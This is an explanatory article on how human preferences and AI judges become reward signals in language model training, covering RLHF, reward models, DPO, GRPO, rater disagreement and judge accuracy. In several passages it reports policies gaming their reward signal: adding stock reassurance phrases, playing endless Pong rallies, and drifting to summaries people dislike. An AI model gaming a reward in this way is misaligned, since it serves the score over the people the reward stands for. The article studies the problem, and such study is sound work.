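# Preference data and AI judges as reward signals for subjective quality in language model training

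## How a judgment of quality becomes a training reward

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward. No such program exists for most writing, advice and conversation, so developers take the reward from people's judgments of quality or from a model used in place of those judgments.

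If a user asks for a condolence note of under 120 words to a colleague, Maria, whose father has died, a program can count the words, search for Maria's name and check that the note has no bullet points. It cannot determine whether the note sounds sincere or assumes a faith that the family may not hold. A developer could write a crude rule for tone, such as one point for every "sorry", but a model trained on that rule would soon repeat the word throughout the note. Such open-ended requests are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts in its data, against roughly 18% for classification and question answering, where automatic scoring is easier.

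### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token. The policy draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different notes, and training uses that variation. The policy samples one or more notes, and a scorer gives each a reward, normally a single number for the whole text. An update algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring notes and lowers it for those in low-scoring ones. These steps repeat over many thousands of prompts.

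The training update uses only the score, not the reason for it. Whatever trait earned a note a high score becomes more likely, whether that was tact or length.

Most versions of the loop also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

R = r − β · log(p_new / p_start)

where r is the score, p_new is the probability that the current policy assigns to the answer, p_start is the probability under the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. If the current policy has become 20 times as likely to write a certain note as the starting model was, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the note loses 0.3 from its score. Stiennon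 and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort on which they had trained the scorer.

### A short history of human and AI feedback

The modern method of turning human judgments into a training reward comes from work on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train behavior that people can recognize but cannot easily define or demonstrate. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network separate from the policy learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This network was necessary because a policy needs far more scores than people can supply. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than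 1% of what the policy did. They were asked for comparisons because they found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

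Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked sampled answers. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On the team's test prompts, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

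Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces some or all of the human choices with those of a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this for harmlessness. A language model guided by 16 written principles supplied 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, while people still chose the more helpful of two answers in 135,296 comparisons. Researchers at Google later extended AI feedback to helpfulness and summarization, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

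### Where the number comes from

**A direct reward function** computes the reward by a fixed rule. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. A test suite for code and the word limit on Maria's note work the same way. Rules for scoring quality also exist, but they measure something related to quality rather than quality itself. ROUGE, a long-standing metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched labelers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from their imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from their policy trained with human feedback.

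**A reward model** is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score. Developers usually make it from a language model, by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single number. The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one somebody preferred. Since nobody has told the network what any score should be, the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A winning is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

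P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

Say the reward model gives one condolence note a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first note is 0.73. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

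loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If the labeler chose the first note, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chose the other, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores much harder, toward the opposite order. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the recorded choices.

Adding 5 to both scores gives the notes 7 and 6, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss stay the same. A reward model's score therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score, and a 7 does not by itself mean "good". Developers pick the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

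The basic method has practical variants. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt with little extra reading. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is plainly better, and the unmodified formula gives such mistakes a probability near zero.

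**An AI judge** is a language model that evaluates answers in words, scores or choices, either because a prompt instructs it to or because developers have trained it further to do so. Research papers often class it as a "generative reward model". In pointwise judging, the judge reads one answer and returns a score, perhaps from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers and picks the better one. With either method, the developer can add a reference answer to the prompt, and can also have the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, which makes it a reasoning judge. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that judges that generate text usually respond more slowly than models that only output a number. Speed matters because a training run may need millions of verdicts.

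A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria. For the note to Maria, the criteria might be that it acknowledges her father's death plainly (weight 5), offers some specific help (weight 3) and avoids religious assumptions (weight 2). The judge answers yes or no for each. A note that meets the first and last criteria but offers no specific help earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the method, calls this explicit aggregation. Under implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list with its weights and returns a single overall score. Explicit aggregation lets a developer see which criterion changed the reward, but the weights need tuning and can be fragile. Wolfe also points out that a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is a direct reward function. With the usual rubric for a subjective task, a language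 model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a person or, often, another language model must first write the criteria.

A judge can score each new answer as the policy writes it during training, or it can label pairs of answers beforehand, which developers then use to train an ordinary reward model. Bai and colleagues used the second approach. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one of the 16 principles, drawn at random, and asked which reply fit the principle better, (A) or (B). They used the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters as the label, which might be 0.7 to 0.3, and reward models trained on these graded labels led to much better results than those trained on all-or-nothing ones. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels drifted toward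 extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behavior by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the same reply preferred but removed most of the confidence from the label.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced **DPO**, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer or reinforcement learning. Its simple loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both likelihoods measured against the starting model's. The loss is derived from the Bradley-Terry model combined with a KL penalty.

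### From scores to updates

A score of 6 from a judge should make an answer more likely if the policy usually earns 4, but less likely if it usually earns 8. The update therefore uses the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the expected reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. It subtracts that average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

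Suppose the policy writes four notes to Maria and a pointwise judge scores them 4, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6, so the differences are −2, 0, 0 and 2. Their squares average 2, so the standard deviation, in the form *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses, is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Every token of the best note, including any clumsy phrase, gets the same push upward, and every token of the worst gets the same push downward. The two middle notes contribute only through the KL penalty. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, so that one lucky score cannot change the policy much.

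Subtracting the average removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined, so scores of 9, 11, 11 and 13 would produce the same four advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of also removing the size of the differences. Scores of 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 also give −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the judge's scores, moves the policy as much as a difference of two points.

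The opposite problem arises when all the scores in a group are the same. *RePO* (2025) notes that every response then has zero advantage, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With right-or-wrong rewards this happens on questions that are too easy or too hard, but with a judge it can happen on any prompt because, as Wolfe observes, judges tend to return the same few values on their scale.

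Pairwise verdicts need one more step, because "the second note is better than the first" is not a number that GRPO can average. A common solution is to hold a small tournament. Liu and colleagues note that repeated pairwise comparisons can build a ranking, and the share of comparisons that each answer wins can serve as its reward. Four notes make six pairs, and each note takes part in three. Suppose the pairwise judge agrees with the scores above about the best and worst notes but also finds a difference between the two that tied at 6:

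| Note | Pointwise score | Advantage from score | Pairs won | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1.41 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| D | 8 | 1.41 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

Notes B and C now carry information, but the number of verdicts required grows quickly with group size. A group of four needs six comparisons and a group of sixteen needs 120. Both figures double if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel any effect of which note came first. Win rates also measure quality only relative to the group. They average one half in every group, so the best of four dreadful notes gets the same 1.0 as the best of four excellent ones.

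### Ranking well and holding up under training

Any of these signals can rank existing answers well and still fail once a policy is trained to maximize it. The obvious test is to collect pairs of answers, have people choose the better one in each pair, and count how often the signal agrees. But during training, the policy keeps producing new answers, and the updates reinforce whichever score highest, including answers unlike any in the test.

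If people usually prefer the warmer of two condolence notes, and the warmer notes often contain a phrase such as "you are in my thoughts", a reward model that gives the phrase a high score will rank those pairs correctly. A policy trained against that model can learn that adding the phrase raises the score of every note, and that three such phrases may raise it more than one. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained too long on their AI-labeled signal. The policy began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

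When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies. The early comparisons covered only part of what good play involves. To fix this, they kept collecting human comparisons as the policy changed.

In the summarization work, reward models predicted human preferences well on fixed pairs but became unreliable when policies were trained heavily against them. On news articles, a kind of text absent from its training comparisons, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% agreement among labelers. The team also trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked people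 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light training, but with more training people liked them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually its scores became "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that people tended to prefer the summaries it rated lower. Because the two results come from different versions of the reward model, they do not show that a single model was accurate on fixed pairs and then failed in training. They still illustrate why Liu and colleagues, reviewing later work, recommend testing a reward model in the role it will play, since accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict how it performs in reinforcement learning.

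## What theory says comparisons can and cannot convey

A signal can rank answers well and still train a policy badly, partly because of the training objective. Maximizing reward under a KL penalty has an exact solution, from which one can calculate how a small scoring error, a disagreement among raters or a shared preference for familiar wording would affect the trained policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

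Take a single prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that a policy gives to answer y. Training tries to maximize

J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p_start(y))

where Σ is a sum over every possible answer. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Now give each answer a weight, w(y) = p_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Since r(y) equals β · log(exp(r(y)/β)), the two sums collapse into one:

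J(p) = −β · Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / w(y))

The weights are not yet probabilities, because they do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p_best(y) = p_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this distribution, J(p) equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p_best. Since Z does not depend on p, J(p) is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at p = p_best. To get p_best, multiply each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1.

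Nobody can compute Z, which runs over every text the model could write, but it cancels in any comparison of two answers:

p_best(A) / p_best(B) = (p_start(A) / p_start(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training continues until the objective cannot be improved further. Real training does not fully meet either condition. A network cannot set the probability of each text independently, and developers commonly stop after a few passes over the prompts, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The formula therefore describes the limit that training moves toward, and actual runs stop before reaching it.

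### Deriving DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p_best(y) / p_start(y)) + β · log Z

Every policy is thus the optimum for some reward, which one can read off from how much more or less likely the policy has made each answer. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β · log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out. With the policy under training in place of p_best, W for the preferred answer and L for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

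loss = −log σ(β · log(p_new(W) / p_start(W)) − β · log(p_new(L) / p_start(L)))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the reward model's loss with log-ratios in place of scores.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the predicted chance that W wins is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the policy then becomes twice as likely to write W and half as likely to write L, with β at 1, the predicted chance rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, the chance rises only to 53%, and reaching 80% would require shifting the odds between the two answers by a factor of about a million. A low β in DPO lets the policy move far from its starting point because small moves reduce the loss only slightly. Each update also gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the policy orders it, so pairs it already orders correctly and confidently have little effect.

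DPO does not require a separate reward model, sampling new answers during training, or estimating an expected reward. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it shares every problem below that comes from fitting a single score to many people's choices. It also learns from a fixed set of pairs. The derivation assumes that the policy's probabilities can take any values, but the loss constrains them only on the answers in the data, and only through a difference between the two answers in each pair. The loss can fall while both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor, and the data do not determine which other answers become more likely as a result. Many public datasets contain answers from a model other than the one being trained. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first training the starting policy to imitate the preferred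 answers in such cases, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

### Small errors and narrow majorities

The reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, so a small difference in reward can become a large difference in odds. Suppose a judge finds two condolence notes equally good but adds 0.2 to the reward of one because it contains a quotation. If the starting policy was equally likely to write either, the odds in favor of the note with the quotation become exp(0.2/β), which is about 1.2 to 1 when β is 1 and about 55 to 1 when β is 0.05. One experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* used β values ranging from 0.05 to 5.

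The same happens when raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer note A to note B, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the starting odds are even, the formula then gives odds of 1.5^(1/β) in favor of A.

| β | Odds from a bonus of 0.2 | Share of note A when 60% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 69% |
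| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 99.97% |

When β is 1, the policy reproduces the split among the raters, but when β is 0.1, it almost never writes the note that four in ten of them preferred.

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and the trained policy writes A nearly every time. Whether that is a fault depends on why raters disagree. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single scale of quality on which A is slightly better, with some random variation in people's choices. If that is correct, the policy should write A nearly every time. But the split would be the same if 60% of raters always wanted a plain note and 40% always wanted a warm one, and then the policy would rarely write what a large minority wants. The developer can distinguish these cases only by recording who made each choice.

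β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. Doubling all of a judge's scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, and GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group, changes the scale from one prompt to the next. A developer who copies a β from someone else's training run has not copied the strength of its penalty.

### Raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a Bradley-Terry model learns from pooled data. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or reading of the instructions. It proves that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here means the average probability that an answer beats the other answers in the pool.

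Suppose three raters rank three notes A, B, C, and two raters rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A by the same margin but beats C unanimously, so its average is 70%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work that connects machine learning and voting, lists passing over an option that beats every other head-to-head among the known failures of Borda counting. The choice of B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and two raters rank A last. C's influence on the result is harder to defend, because C is nobody's first choice, yet A would have won if the developer had left C out.

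The three raters who like A could also make it win by lying. If they reported that they prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 40%, and A would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists have long known about in Borda elections.

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from the information and 20% gain twenty, it is worth 3.2 units per user on average. But answers that include it lose four comparisons in five, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. They prove that no procedure can always rank answers correctly by average value from comparisons of this kind, however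 much data it has. They do not claim that average value is always the better target, and they warn that a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed list of answers, and a score that can vary freely for each answer. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. The pairs usually come from a model's own samples, so the average gives more weight to the kinds of answers the model writes often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites the further objection that elections have few candidates, while a language model has a vast, structured space of outputs that shifts during training. But the central assumption, that one score has to stand for many people or purposes, does describe common practice.

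Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The team then took prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply and measured how often a reward model scored that reply above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a reward model trained only on the helpfulness data, 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. But the harmlessness model was only 49.5% accurate on helpfulness, about the same as chance. The team also trained reward models that output a spread of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the spread. The better version lowered the rate to 13.4% and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both. The team reported these figures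 only for the reward models, not for policies trained on their scores.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average satisfaction a training method can lose in this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that raters always choose the answer they value more, however small the difference. Gölz and colleagues instead give each rater a personal Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a sharpness k. When k is 5, a rater picks the better answer 99% of the time if the difference in value is 1, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.1. Raters who hardly care choose almost at random, so how often they choose each answer carries some information about how much they care.

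When each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly k/2. Distortion is the best possible average value divided by the average value the policy achieves, and k is the Bradley-Terry parameter for how strongly choices follow differences in value. At k = 5 the exact bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case the policy achieves about 39% of the possible average value. For RLHF and DPO, Gölz and colleagues found a worst case at least about twice as bad when k is large, even with no limit on how far the policy may move. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. It has no bound at all if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, as when a developer deliberately pairs contrasting answers. These are worst cases over every possible population of raters, so they do not predict the loss for a particular population.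 They also depend on people's choices becoming more random in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no set of scores fits. Suppose one rater ranks the notes A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three notes the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split in every pair.

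*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model that reads two answers together and outputs the probability that a random person prefers the first. The method then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Two players who both use such a policy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching to another. In the example, the solution is to write each note a third of the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such a mixture remains well defined when preferences are cyclic and no single answer beats all the others. Adding a KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique, according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026). In training, the policy writes one answer, an opponent built from the policy's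 current and starting versions writes another, and the reward is the predicted chance that the policy's answer wins.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy serves a divided population better than a policy that maximizes a reward model's score. Their example has three types of rater in almost equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, the reward model gives one answer a slightly higher score, and the policy that maximizes the score always gives that answer. If that type becomes slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to a different answer. The Nash policy stays close to an even mixture of answers in both cases.

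The example depends on having almost no KL penalty. If the rarer type makes up 32.3% of raters and each of the others 33.8%, the top and bottom scores in the Bradley-Terry fit differ by only about 0.02. With β at 0.1 and an even start, the formula for p_best gives shares of about 37%, 33% and 30%, which stay fairly even instead of collapsing. The Nash approach has a clearer advantage when the penalty is weak or the majorities are larger. Its advantage is also clearer in the results of Gölz and colleagues, where its distortion stays at about k/2 with or without a limit on the KL divergence. How often pooled judgments of writing form circles remains an open question. Munos and colleagues show that a pooled circle is possible but not that it is common, and they note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences at all.

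### A taste for familiar text

People who agree with one another can still share a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor text that feels familiar, and they measure familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives to the text. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p_start(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the taste. Putting this into the formula for the optimum, the second term becomes exp((α/β) · log p_start(y)), which is p_start(y) to the power α/β. Combined with the p_start(y) already there, it gives

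p_best(y) ∝ p_start(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Raising a distribution to a power above 1 makes its likely outcomes more likely and its rare ones rarer. Take three equally good openings for the note to Maria, which the starting policy writes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α and β both at 0.1 the power is 2, and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. With β at 0.05 the power is 3, and they become 78%, 17% and 5%. No opening is better than another, so the taste for the familiar acts as a tiebreaker, and it acts more strongly the weaker the KL penalty. A perfectly trained reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the taste faithfully.

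To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset rated by humans. They tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a pretrained model was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other datasets, where they could not match the answers for correctness, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. GPT-4 had labeled one of those datasets, so the pattern also appears with an AI judge.

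Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so α must first be divided by the number of tokens. For a text of 200 tokens, with β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03 rather than 6.7. The effect can still be large, because whole texts differ enormously in probability. If raters' odds favor the more typical of two equally correct answers by 1.42 to 1, the optimum at that β multiplies the model's starting odds of producing that answer over the other by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

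The argument is weaker where it assumes that equally correct answers are equally good. Familiar wording may also be clearer or better organized, in which case part of α is real quality. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained to imitate examples can become too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data, though it accepts that preference training has reduced variety in earlier experiments. Some of the lost variety can be recovered. When Zhang and colleagues asked trained models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

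### Why accuracy is not enough

The formula for p_best depends on the size of the scores, but accuracy on preference pairs depends only on their order. A judge that gives the best note 6.01 and the worst 5.99 may rank every pair correctly, but with β at 0.1 the odds between them move only to 1.2 to 1. Squeezing the scores together has the same effect on the optimum as raising the KL penalty.

Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows training. Reward variance here is how much the scores vary over the answers that the current policy tends to write. When it is low, the expected reward hardly changes as the policy changes, so each update makes little progress. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times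 longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy, while one that ranks most answers wrongly can be fast if it gives a clearly higher score to a good answer that the policy already sometimes writes. Because the variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, the best reward model for one starting policy may be a poor one for another.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated one strong reward model as the truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several others. One of these ranked answers exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were compressed, with a variance of 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. True reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. After one pass over the data,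 the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which the team deliberately built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters in longer training, because true reward eventually stopped rising or fell when the reward model was inaccurate. In best-of-N sampling, where a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a reward model that ranks answers perfectly needs no other property. The bound on training time holds for language models in general, but the comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes a simplified policy, with a separate adjustable number for every answer, and exact updates, whereas real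 training estimates its updates from samples. The experiments suggest that the conclusions carry over to real training, although they used a reward model as the true reward.

An accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally, though some do far more damage in training than others. Suppose a judge's score for each note is off by a random amount that is drawn anew each time and averages zero. The training objective depends only on the expected reward, so the errors cancel out, and their main effect is to slow learning. Random mistakes in preference labels also do little harm. If one label in ten is flipped, an answer that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 82%, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but the order stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a more general version: with enough data, a Bradley-Terry fit orders answers by their average value as long as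 the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. That condition fails if raters are more erratic about long, technical answers than about short ones.

A bonus for quotations does not cancel out. It may hardly affect the judge's accuracy, because few notes in a test set contain a quotation and even fewer are close enough in quality for 0.2 points to reverse their order. In training, though, the policy can earn the bonus on every note by adding a quotation, as it could with a stock phrase of sympathy. Random mistakes can also become systematic. A reward model trained on a limited number of labels fits some of their noise and then repeats the same error whenever it scores the same answer, so training can push the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. More labels reduce the errors that come from noise, but if the raters share a bias, more labels only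 make the reward model learn it more reliably.

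## How often judges and reward models agree with people

Researchers report accuracy on preference pairs more often than any other figure because it is easy to measure, though it may be an incomplete guide to training. They measure it on pairs the judge or reward model has not seen, where guessing scores 50%. What counts as a good score depends on how often people agree with one another, which varies greatly between tasks.

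### How high a score can go

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, strong AI judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

It may seem odd that a judge could agree with people more often than people agree with each other. But when two people disagree, both may be making erratic choices, whereas a judge that has learned what most people prefer adds no noise of its own. Suppose every pair has an answer that the majority would choose, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both pick the majority's answer or both pick the other one, so

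p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p ≈ 0.84. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would match a single rater's label 84% of the time, and no judge could do better. A judge that scored 73% would be about as reliable as one typical rater.

The calculation assumes that raters choose independently, that there are no ties, and that p is the same for every rater and every pair. The assumption about pairs is false, since some choices are easy and others are close. In the extreme case, raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible judge also scores 73%. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs falls between this case and the one where p is the same for every pair, so when raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

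The ceiling also depends on how researchers made the labels. If each label is the majority vote of three raters with p = 0.84, a perfect judge scores about 93%. Dropping pairs on which the raters split raises the ceiling further. Scores from tests with different kinds of labels are therefore not directly comparable.

A low agreement rate can still be close to the highest possible. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Two experts agreed only 58% of the time, so by the same calculation a judge could match a single expert at most 70% of the time. The AI judge did so 68% of the time, though this estimate is rough because there were only ten pairs (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%). It matched the majority of the five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs.

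### Stories ranked by upvotes

The largest of these tests for fiction is *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* pairs stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more upvotes as preferred.

Raw vote counts would make poor labels, so the team filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two counts in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the story posted later, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The filters mattered more than quantity. Small reward models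 trained on much larger sets leveled off at 65% accuracy without controls for posting time, and at 70% without controls for length.

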